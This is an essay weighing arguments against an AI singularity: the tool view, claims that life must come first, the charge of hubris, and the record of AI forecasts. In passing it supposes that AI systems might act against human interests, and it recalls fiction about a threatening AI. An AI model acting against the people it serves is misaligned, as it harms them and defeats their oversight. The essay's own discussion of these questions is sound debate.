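The tool view is that computers do not understand anything, have no aims, and cannot produce anything new. Noë holds some version of each claim. A singularity could still happen if the first two are true, but perhaps not if the third is.

The claim that computers lack understanding is decades old. A column in Salmagundi recommends Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which portrays programs as very fast systems for shuffling tokens without understanding what they mean. Other recent critics focus on consciousness. Tallis wrote *The Fantasy of Conscious Machines* in response to a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot had shown signs of sentience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that people who confuse themselves with their machines overestimate the machines and underestimate themselves.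 He also considers the possibility that AI systems might act against human interests, so he thinks a machine could cause serious trouble without being conscious.

A tool that understands nothing can still help build a better tool. Suppose an engineer writes a program that moves a few components in a chip's layout at random, calculates how fast the new layout would run, and keeps the change if it is faster. After a million rounds, the layout may be much better than anything the engineer could have drawn, although the program does not understand what a chip is. The engineer then manufactures the chip and runs the same program on it, and the next million rounds take less time.

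The program gets faster but not more intelligent, and it will eventually run out of improvements to find, so this is not yet an intelligence explosion. A defender of the tool view could argue that only understanding would let it find more, but machines' record as designers could disprove that.

People who want better AI can supply the aims that a machine lacks, without giving a new order at every step. Lovelace's twenty-five cards would produce one Bernoulli number after another, using each result to calculate the next. Similarly, a person could order a machine to design a machine that is better at design, and to give that new machine the same order. The comparison is imperfect because Lovelace's cards never change, whereas in an intelligence explosion the method of design would improve.

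Noë's point about games suggests a more serious difficulty. The engineer's program works because everyone accepts "faster" as a score, but "more intelligent" is not a score everyone accepts. Somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement, notice when machines score well without being more useful, and choose a better measure. If machines cannot do this because nothing matters to them, people will have to stay involved, and their speed will limit the process.

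Suppose each generation of machines takes twelve months to develop, and people need one of those months to judge the results and set the next goal. Even if the other eleven months shrink to nothing, there can be only one new generation a month. That rules out the speed explosion, in which each step takes half as long as the one before, but not a singularity. If each generation were 10 per cent more capable than the last, as in the earlier example, machines would pass a hundred times the human level in 49 generations, or about four years.

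The claim about novelty is different because every step in Good's chain requires a new design. If computers could contribute nothing to finding it, people would have to do all the designing. But it is hard to find anyone who makes so strong a claim. Lovelace expected results that nobody would have thought of, and Halpern describes programs that pick out features nobody specified. Noë grants at the start of his Aeon essay that people can use computers to invent things and solve problems. If a person and a computer together invent a better computer, it is an improvement regardless of who gets the credit.

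The remaining claim is that computers cannot supply a new framework, such as a method nobody knew how to ask for or a game nobody was playing. Whether this would prevent a singularity depends on how far machines can improve within the existing framework. If today's ways of building AI can take machines well beyond human ability, nobody needs a new framework. If progress stalls before then, people will have to invent the next approach, at human speed. Noë's essay gives no reason to expect a stall, because it is about what thinking is, not how much further current methods can go.

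### A tool because people keep it one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the tool view that makes no claims about minds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal, meaning that people should treat it like other powerful technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they explain that a more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. Developers have to turn the model into products, users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to change. They expect each of these steps to take time, however quickly the models improve.

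They apply this reasoning to self-improvement, which they think would not lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. Narayanan, whom the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes, says that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual slow patterns. In September 2025 the two also thought that researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, but they did not base their argument on that judgement.

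They cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, as evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of these, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. O'Reilly gives figures of less than 1 per cent for the free version and less than 7 per cent for the paid one.

The public can be slow to take up a new capability, but a company that trains a better model can use it to develop the next one straight away, without waiting for doctors and farmers to change their habits. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden transformation of society than against a sudden rise in what machines can do. A critique titled *AI is not normal technology* makes the related complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier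 technologies.

Obstacles to using AI count against a singularity only if they also slow its development. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting human-level AI to arrive only after people have used AI extensively in the real world. If machines can learn some skills only through years of work in offices and hospitals, slow adoption will slow their improvement too. This is plausible for a skill like running a company, but less so for writing the code that trains a model, because a laboratory can test that code on its own computers.

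Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Noë, who says writing and the abacus made people smarter, that tools are part of human ability. Their guide says that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, not because of biology. Better AI therefore raises the human standard that a superintelligence would have to beat. They predicted, for example, that AI would not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software. They contrast this with chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. Their argument works only as long as the people add something, because if a machine forecasts just as well without the team, the team's score reflects only the machine's ability.

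Noë thinks AI is a tool because of what computers are, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends partly on what people do. They say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to it, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They think people can keep AI under control without any scientific breakthrough, though this still requires people to act.

Their view can also be refuted in a way that Noë's cannot. In a footnote they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Noë could accept that such an assistant worked and still maintain that its owner was doing everything.

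## The case that life-like complexity must be created first

In his 2014 essay for New Hampshire Public Radio, Noë makes an artificial amoeba his test for when to start worrying about a singularity. A working personal assistant would not change his mind about machines. He chooses the amoeba because a cell has a life to lead. By feeding and maintaining itself, it turns its surroundings into an environment where some things are good for it and others bad. For this reason he ranks single-celled creatures above clocks and supercomputers, though he grants that they are "not very bright".

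Noë's argument does not show that a machine which doesn't maintain itself could never become a good enough designer to bring about the singularity. An amoeba cannot design anything, and a computer with none of the amoeba's abilities can already beat people at chess. Several biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to supply the missing reason.

### Self-production and goals

Biologists call the ability that Noë admires autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does it. Its metabolism produces large molecules such as proteins and fats. The fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which these molecules fold and fit together, and the membrane preserves those conditions by controlling what passes in and out. Theorists call this circular arrangement organisational closure,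 and *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the idea. A factory, by contrast, takes in raw materials and turns out cars, as Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, but it does not produce itself.

Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, thinks that goals begin with an organism's effort to go on existing, which nobody told it to do. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing that first goal, although it has no thoughts or intentions. But an algorithm, in his view, always serves the goals of whoever supplied its instructions, data and measure of success. He includes language models in this, because people set their task of completing text, even though it is very broad. He therefore considers "AI agent" a gross misnomer and would rather call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

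This is a persuasive account of where goals come from. It does not yet show that a machine needs its own goals to design a better machine, since an engineer can provide the goal. A program does not have to repair the computer it runs on before it can rewrite its own code, either. Jaeger also claims that a system without its own goals cannot have general intelligence, and he worked out the reasons with two colleagues.

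### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, take general intelligence to include reasoning, learning, common sense, choosing one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent a problem. They think all of these abilities depend on noticing affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles an agent's surroundings present, given its goals, such as a step that lets it climb or a locked door that blocks its way.

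Their main example is the engine block of a car. Besides driving the car, it can serve as the frame of a tractor, as a paperweight, as a holder for wine bottles (in the cylinders), or as something to crack coconuts on. Nobody could write down all its uses in advance, and none of them follows logically from another. Knowing that the block makes a good paperweight does not tell you that it will open a coconut. The argument then goes as follows:

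1. A generally intelligent system has to be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list those uses beforehand or deduce one from another.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions within a set of categories that its makers have given it, openly or by implication.
4. So it cannot find a use that lies outside those categories.
5. Organisms can, so no algorithm will ever match their general intelligence.

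A planning program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues reply that the programmer would then have supplied the discovery. They compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by their shape. If a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say any longer what the possibilities are.

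In their view, putting the algorithm into a robot does not help. The robot might bump into the engine block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to look for those properties. If opening the coconut took several steps and the early ones brought no visible progress, the robot would succeed only by luck.

The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. The three facts the planner needed are general, and none is about engine blocks and coconuts together. A system that had learned millions of such facts could combine them into uses no programmer had thought of. Roli and colleagues would call this mere recombination. But their own example of human improvisation is somebody plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a rag soaked in wax and some duct tape, which also combines familiar properties of familiar things. If that counts as real novelty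 when a person does it, they need to explain why it would not count when a machine does.

They do consider trained systems, and say that a learning program can detect patterns only among the variables in its data and that its designers choose what counts as success. This is true, but how much it rules out depends on what the variables are. A language model's variables are fragments of text, and text can describe any use of an engine block that a person can describe, so the model's "box of bricks" is about as large as language itself.

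Roli and colleagues also argue that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its actions come from its own history. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a forum discussion, objects that language models have plenty of internal history. The results of training are stored in gigabytes of learned numbers, and the text of a long conversation acts as a shorter-term memory. The commenter is right that two systems with different training will respond differently to the same input. This undermines the idea that a trained system merely reacts, but it doesn't make either system an organism, because Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system that keeps rebuilding itself.

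The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Roli and colleagues compare it to Gödel's theorem, which showed that no formal theory captures every truth about numbers. Mathematicians still use number theory for most problems, and can extend it when they meet a truth it does not capture. Likewise, programmers can extend an algorithm to cover a behaviour it lacked, though they will never cover every behaviour. Roli and colleagues also accept that people may build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". An intelligence explosion would require a machine that was better than people at designing machines, not one that could do everything a crow can do.

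Roli and colleagues only briefly consider the objection that AI systems will replace the engineers who design AI and so overcome today's limits. They answer that general intelligence is impossible within the present framework, whatever might come after it, and suggest that robots made from living cells may offer a way past this limit. They do not address whether machines within the present framework could take over the engineers' work without having general intelligence.

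### A world to act in, and feelings about it

In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article, Francis Heylighen raised an objection about surroundings more than metabolism. He argued that a brain in a vat could not become superintelligent because intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the world through senses and movement. He still expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from people, computers and other technology working together as a "global brain", which is close to one of the routes Vinge had described.

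*Shared worlds, shared minds* similarly contrasts living things with current AI. Living things learn while acting and trying to stay alive, and even seeing usually begins with an action, such as moving the eyes. Generative AI systems learn passively.

That describes the first stage of training a language model well, since the model only predicts text that people have written. It is less accurate for an AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else, because the agent's actions affect what it encounters next. Its environment is much simpler than a bird's, but it is the one in which people develop software. Heylighen's objection is stronger where progress depends on how physical materials behave. To discover a better material for chips, a machine would have to run experiments or wait for people to run them, however fast it could think.

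The physicist Robert Logan argued in 2017 that a singularity would require conscious computers, and that computers cannot be conscious. In his view, they perceive nothing because they have no senses. They also have no emotions, so they have no desire to communicate, and therefore no inner voice and no awareness of any thoughts. He added that emotions improve human reasoning, so a machine without them could not reach human intelligence.

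Only this last point concerns what a computer can do. Emotions help people decide quickly what deserves attention, and a person without them might well make a poor engineer. But a machine might direct its attention by some other means, or examine far more options. To establish that every good designer needs emotions, Logan would have to show that neither could work.

### Modelling a brain

The most sweeping argument comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence, they say, is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. But the nervous system is a complex system, and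 they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system not only has many parts but also takes in energy, changes its own components and boundaries, and may develop quite differently after a tiny change at the start. The weather is a familiar example. They agree that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but think those laws do not let anyone calculate what such systems will do. In their view, overcoming this limit would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They compare hoping for artificial general intelligence to hoping for a perpetual motion machine.

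Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to the singularity, which would require a machine that could engineer a more intelligent one. At least in the early stages, this machine would need people's help, so it would have to communicate persuasively with them in pursuit of very complicated goals. Landgrebe and Smith argue that only a machine with general intelligence could do this, and that such a machine is impossible. They kept the core argument in the second edition of their book (2025).

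William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have proved less than they claim. He accepts at most that emulating the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, which would not make it impossible in principle or rule out theories of some other kind. The comparison with perpetual motion also seems unfair, because no perpetual motion machine has ever existed and the laws of physics forbid them all, whereas the human brain is an intelligent physical system.

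Predicting a particular system is harder than making another of the same kind. Meteorologists cannot say where a given storm will be in a month, but they can simulate storms that form, turn and die away much as real ones do. Copying a particular person's mind might require the accurate predictions that Landgrebe and Smith say are unobtainable, but a machine with human abilities would only need to handle problems about as well as people do.

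The argument depends most heavily on the premise that emulation is the only way. Landgrebe and Smith discuss other strategies in the book and reject them. But developers built language models without starting from a mathematical model of how people write. They set up a learning procedure, which found numbers that worked. Landgrebe and Smith can say that the resulting systems still fall short of general intelligence, and they accept that AI succeeds at particular tasks such as translation. They can no longer assume, though, that an ability stays out of reach until somebody can write down its mathematics.

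Their claim about persuasion is also dated. In 2023 they asked why our dealings with AI, such as a bank's computers, were still so unsatisfactory, and one part of the book argues that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Chatbots are now best known for conversation. They may still not have mastered language, but a machine would not have to master it to get the chips, electricity or advice it needed, because AI developers already want their machines to improve and don't need to be persuaded.

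### How far people have got in making life

Biologists have come closest to creating artificial life, which on this view must precede a singularity, by rewriting the genetic instructions of existing cells. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States synthesised the genome of a bacterium, about 1.08 million chemical letters long, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and multiplied under the new instructions. In 2016 the institute announced a version with only 531,000 letters and 473 genes. Its genome was smaller than that of any natural cell known to reproduce independently, but the researchers did not know what 149 of the genes were for.

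Neither cell was made from scratch. The researchers took most of the sequence from a natural bacterium and put the genome into a living cell, which provided the membrane, the machinery for reading genes and a running metabolism. Seth notes that in synthetic biology generally, people have so far modified existing cells rather than created new ones from scratch. Xenobots, small moving clusters that the biologist Michael Levin's group assembles from frog cells, behave in new ways, but they too are made from cells that were already alive.

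Other laboratories start with non-living parts. They enclose purified molecules in a fatty membrane, and some of the resulting droplets can read genes and make proteins. Researchers have also got such droplets to copy DNA, grow or divide. The hard part is combining these abilities in one droplet that replaces all of its own machinery, generation after generation, as an amoeba does.

Simulating a nervous system is a different task, and Chalmers's emulation argument depends on how far such simulation can go. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2024 a team in Beijing connected detailed models of 136 of those neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged toward food as a real worm does. In the same year, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. A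 simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding.

These are real achievements, but getting from the worm's wiring diagram to that model took 38 years. A diagram shows which cells are connected but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Neither simulated animal eats or repairs itself, so Noë would have no reason to count either as an artificial amoeba.

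Researchers in artificial life have tried to recreate evolution in software. In the simulations Tierra and Avida, from the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the computer's resources. Some of Avida's programs came to live off others, as parasites or predators. But Roli and colleagues, relying on studies from 2000 and 2003, report that such simulations always stop becoming more complex at some point. They think this happens because Avida's programs can exploit a "new" food source only if somebody made it a possible food source when setting up the simulation. Real organisms find opportunities that nobody put there, and Roli and colleagues conclude that evolution without limits requires living agents.

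Another explanation is that the simulated worlds may have been too small and too uniform to reward anything more complicated. Both explanations predict that evolution will stall in Avida, so the stall isn't evidence for one over the other. Google researchers described an experiment in 2024 that counts a little against the idea that software only returns what its makers put in. They filled a simulation with short random programs that could overwrite one another, and self-copying programs eventually appeared, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying. The experiment was about how copying might begin, and did not show that complexity would keep increasing afterwards.

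The life-first writers are therefore right that nobody is close to building an amoeba, let alone a person, out of non-living parts. But language models have learned to write software and work through difficult mathematics without relying on this research, so life was not a precondition for those abilities.

### What life might be necessary for

The word "precondition" leaves open what life is needed for. Life might be needed for consciousness, for agency (needs and goals that arise from the system itself), or for skill at designing machines. Good's argument assumes only the design skill, so a life-first argument can refute it only by showing that a lifeless machine could not be skilled enough.

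Seth makes the most careful case that consciousness depends on life. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Its most important predictions are about the body, because its main function is to keep the body alive, and Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. The work of staying alive continues inside every cell. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Seth admits in Noema that he has no conclusive argument for this position and that it remains a minority view.

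Seth does not extend it to intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do, whereas consciousness is about whether being that system feels like anything. He thinks it plausible that neither logic nor the laws of nature require the two to occur together, although he allows that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness. He also explains why simulation might be enough for intelligence but not for consciousness. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, but since intelligence is about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may be intelligent behaviour. For instance, a factory could build from a blueprint produced by a simulated engineer.

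Seth allows that some kinds of intelligence might depend on properties of living matter that no computer can simulate well enough, which could support the life-first view. He does not suggest that designing computers is one of those kinds. Logan, who makes consciousness a condition of the singularity, can therefore cite Seth for the claim that computers are probably not conscious, but not for the claim that a lack of consciousness would stop them from designing better computers.

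Noë and Jaeger are mostly thinking of a machine's own agency. In his 2015 essay on the ethics of the singularity, which GBH also carried, Noë presents a dilemma to those who want to give superintelligent machines human values. If machines cannot have values, we are only talking about making appliances safe. If they can, they are persons like us, with needs and interests, and imposing our values on them would be a form of slavery. This is a good challenge to anyone who switches between describing machines as persons and as products. But the first half of the dilemma supports sceptics less than Noë suggests, because an appliance with no values might still design a better appliance.

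Even agency may not require a metabolism. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* distinguishes the modest claim that mind develops out of life from the stronger claim that mind and life are the same thing. The stronger claim rules out artificial minds because machines have the wrong biology. Some researchers who study how agency develops, from bacteria up to people, instead see it as a challenge for robotics to create agency directly in how a machine senses and moves, without the biological foundation. If roboticists succeeded, Noë's amoeba would illustrate only one way of becoming an agent.

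That leaves the question of whether skill at design depends on life. Evidence for this would include machines' designs no longer improving as developers added data, computing power and better tools, while people kept making progress on the same problems. The failures would also need to follow a pattern. If machines failed at long or unusual tasks of every sort, they might just need more training. The life-first explanation would look much better if they kept failing at tasks where somebody had to work out what the problem was, even after developers gave them longer memories and clearer goals. The best evidence would be a direct comparison in which a system that had to maintain itself designed better machines than an otherwise similar system that didn't have to.

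The life-first writers do not offer evidence of this kind. Roli and colleagues rely on a logical argument and on the stalled simulations. They acknowledge that nobody has yet done laboratory tests of the basic abilities their account of agency depends on, so their claim, though it might still be true, is so far closer to a prediction than a finding.

In reply, *Naturalizing relevance realization* contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where useful clues are scarce and often ambiguous, with the "small world" of algorithms, where every problem is already defined. An organism first has to work out what is relevant, and it can do so because some things matter to its survival. In a July 2026 interview for Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), Jaeger discussed judging which problem to solve as a fundamental difference between living things and AI. He grants that machines may outdo people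 at specific tasks, but argues that they will stay narrow however many tasks they master, because nothing is at stake for them. He predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

This reply adds a biological reason for the earlier worry about who decides what counts as an improvement in a singularity. Making a training program run faster is a small-world problem, but choosing the measure of success is a large-world one. On Jaeger's account, a machine left to improve itself would keep raising its scores while the problems it solved became less important.

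People can make those judgements for the machine, which slows the process but does not halt it. The life-first view rules out a singularity only if the judgements become too difficult for people as well. This could happen if machines produced designs that no engineer understood. People might then no longer be able to distinguish an important improvement from a useless one, and if Jaeger is right, the machines could not do so either.

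## The charge that the singularity is human overreach

The charge of hubris is about the people who expect a singularity, while the tool view and the life-first view are claims about machines. Critics use "hubris" for two conflicting accusations.

Critics who call the singularity human overreach may mean that nobody can build machines far more intelligent than people and that it is vain to expect them, or that somebody can build them but should not. The first charge resembles the biblical story of Babel, in which people start building a tower to reach heaven and God confuses their language so that they give up. Readers usually take it as a story about people who think too highly of their own powers. The second resembles Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, in which Victor Frankenstein succeeds in making a living creature but abandons it in horror, and it goes on to kill people he loves.

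If the first critic is right, a singularity is not a realistic prospect. The second critic is worried precisely because it is one. Someone can consistently say that people probably can't build such a machine and would be wrong to try, but the danger is no evidence that they will fail. (Genesis itself is less reassuring than the usual reading. God steps in because otherwise nothing the builders plan will be beyond them.)

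### The comparison with religion

The first charge often takes the form of a comparison with religion. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) complained that AI adds "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field. He objected to the story that AI techniques are leading to a superior and dangerous form of life, which he called a version of the Frankenstein myth. He did not object to the techniques themselves, and had worked on face recognition. He thought that people who welcome rule by machines share a mistaken belief with those who dread it.

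Lanier also compares automatic translation with religions in which people laboured for a god while an elite took the proceeds. Automatic translation began to work in the 1990s, when researchers at IBM and elsewhere matched new documents against huge collections of human translations. Slang and current events keep changing, so the services need fresh examples from millions of translators every day. The translators get nothing, while companies present the result as the work of an artificial mind.

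This is a good argument about who deserves the credit and the money. It counts against a singularity only if machines can never improve without fresh human work to copy. That may have been true of translation in 2014, but whether it is true of designing AI depends on how engineers train the machines, and the comparison with religion can't settle that.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and escape death, which is the part of his forecast most like a hope of salvation. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, an article from about 2014, calls this "the rapture for nerds", after the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The article's more useful complaint is that science fiction tends to skip the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In the novella *True Names* (1981), Vinge explains only in a few paragraphs at the end that the threatening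 AI grew from a scrap of a government security program. In *The Terminator*, the military computer simply "got smart". Such stories may lead readers to assume that intelligence arrives by itself once computers are fast enough, which is the claim that most needs an argument. The complaint is fair against forecasts based only on computing speed, but less fair to Good and Chalmers, who offered an argument that critics have to answer on its merits.

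A Catholic or evangelical critic might object less to the religious feeling than to what it is directed at. Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, an essay in the Human Life Review, accepts that computers have improved enormously but denies that people could ever merge with them. He thinks Kurzweil confuses the mind with information. People know that a dropped egg breaks because they live in a world where eggs break, whereas programmers have had to spell it out for a computer. Morgan concludes that Kurzweil's forecast is a mirror in which people can see their own pride. His objection applies to the merger and to the immortality that is supposed to follow from it, but an intelligence explosion requires neither.

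Noë also thinks we can learn more from the idea of the singularity about the people who came up with it than about machines. In the 2015 essay that GBH carried, he calls the singularity science fiction and adds that fantasies are most telling when they "float free of reality". He takes the wish to control the minds it would produce, which he likens to slavery, as a sign that futurists are stuck in the past. He may be right about some futurists. But his argument about them assumes that the singularity is a fantasy, which he had already decided on other grounds, so it is not evidence that the singularity won't happen.

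### Motives on both sides

A believer in the singularity may be afraid of dying and still be right about machines. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anybody built an aeroplane. That wish led to myths and some fatal experiments, but it was not evidence about whether flight was possible.

People can also have motives for disbelief. In 1950, Alan Turing described an objection to thinking machines that he called "Heads in the Sand", which is that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope that machines can't think. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior, and suspected that intellectuals felt this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. He didn't consider the argument substantial enough to refute, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate. People who make this objection treat a reason for not wanting thinking machines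 as a reason for not expecting them.

Turing answered more fully the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. He rejected this view entirely but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power, since God could surely give an elephant a soul, perhaps after a mutation had given it a suitable brain. The same argument applies to machines, though it might be harder to imagine one with a soul. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, because they would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

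The reply works against Morgan, who writes that soul and mind animate the brain and that no amount of silicon will ever replicate them. He would need to explain why God could not, or would not, give a soul to silicon. The reply also answers the religious form of Frankenstein's crime, in which the inventor takes over God's role, but not the secular form, in which he makes something dangerous and loses control of it.

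Motives do matter when the evidence is thin and a forecaster asks people to trust a date. Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, says he grows suspicious whenever a prophet predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He would like to hear someone, just once, predict it for 2525 or 7510. A reader of his column found a partial example in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer invites people to imagine machines after a hundred thousand years of improvement. Shermer himself guessed that AI would not match human intelligence for centuries. His suspicion fits Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and could well live to see 2030. But any invention has to arrive in some generation's lifetime, so the pattern is a reason to check the forecasts rather than dismiss them.

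### The missed dates

Chalmers lists four forecasts by people who expected a singularity or something close to it. *Popular Science* adds three by two founders of AI research, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Together they look like this in November 2026:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
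| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1970 | Human-level general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2030 | Open |

Five of the deadlines have passed, all without the predicted event. Good and Yudkowsky deserve a little more credit than the table suggests. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not, and a single miss doesn't refute a probability. Yudkowsky disowned his date well before it arrived, and by 2010 his article was labeled "obsolete". Vinge deserves slightly less credit, because the same 1993 paper says that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and nobody had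 created it by 2023.

Chalmers had an explanation for some of these errors. Yudkowsky, for example, had extended the trend in computer hardware, but Chalmers thought that the main obstacle was software, because people still had to find the right algorithms. Progress in hardware can't be used to predict when that will happen. Kurzweil relied on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, and Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought those estimates were too optimistic.

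The failed forecasts should lower confidence in a singularity only moderately. Every forecast of a date before 2040 will fail whether a singularity arrives in 2040 or never arrives. If someone in 1965 gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening within the next 200 years, with every year equally likely, and a 50 per cent chance of never happening, sixty-one years without a singularity should reduce the first figure to about 41 per cent. This assumes that the person learned nothing else about computers in the meantime. The failures are much stronger evidence against anyone who confidently names a year.

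### When the sceptics were too slow

Sceptics have repeatedly undervalued new machines, as Lovelace warned people would. In the *Popular Science* article, the technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that Watson couldn't play chess or drive a car, and said that developers were "just building better and better specialized systems" rather than heading towards general AI. That described the field reasonably well at the time, but today's language models are far more general.

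Better evidence comes from forecasts recorded in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. In late 2025 it asked them about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The best single system had improved greatly, but the number of problems that at least one AI system could solve had risen only from three to five.

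The Forecasting Research Institute had also found the same underestimation on three other tests in an earlier study. In spring 2026, it asked how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

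AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although mathematicians have not finished checking the solution. Todd had given that a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer than the survey, with a median forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

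Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, that experts underestimated it too, and that company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. He says that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, gives much worse results for the optimists. Of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four had missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the website counts a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that is decades out, and because five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample.

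Forecasters have not always underestimated AI, either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that in a survey about progress during 2025, the combined forecast was about right on test scores and too low on company revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

None of this shows that a singularity is coming. A panel can underestimate test scores for years and still be right to doubt that each improvement in machines will keep making the next one easier. But the forecasting record no longer favours only the sceptics. Enthusiasts' predictions did not come true by the dates they gave, but more recently cautious experts expected to wait years for results that arrived in months.

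### Developers who want to go slower

The second charge, that people can build such machines and should not, gained some unexpected supporters in 2026. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies with the most capable AI systems. In January, he was still criticising people who spoke about AI's dangers in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), a complaint close to Lanier's. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to make AI models more capable at a slower pace.

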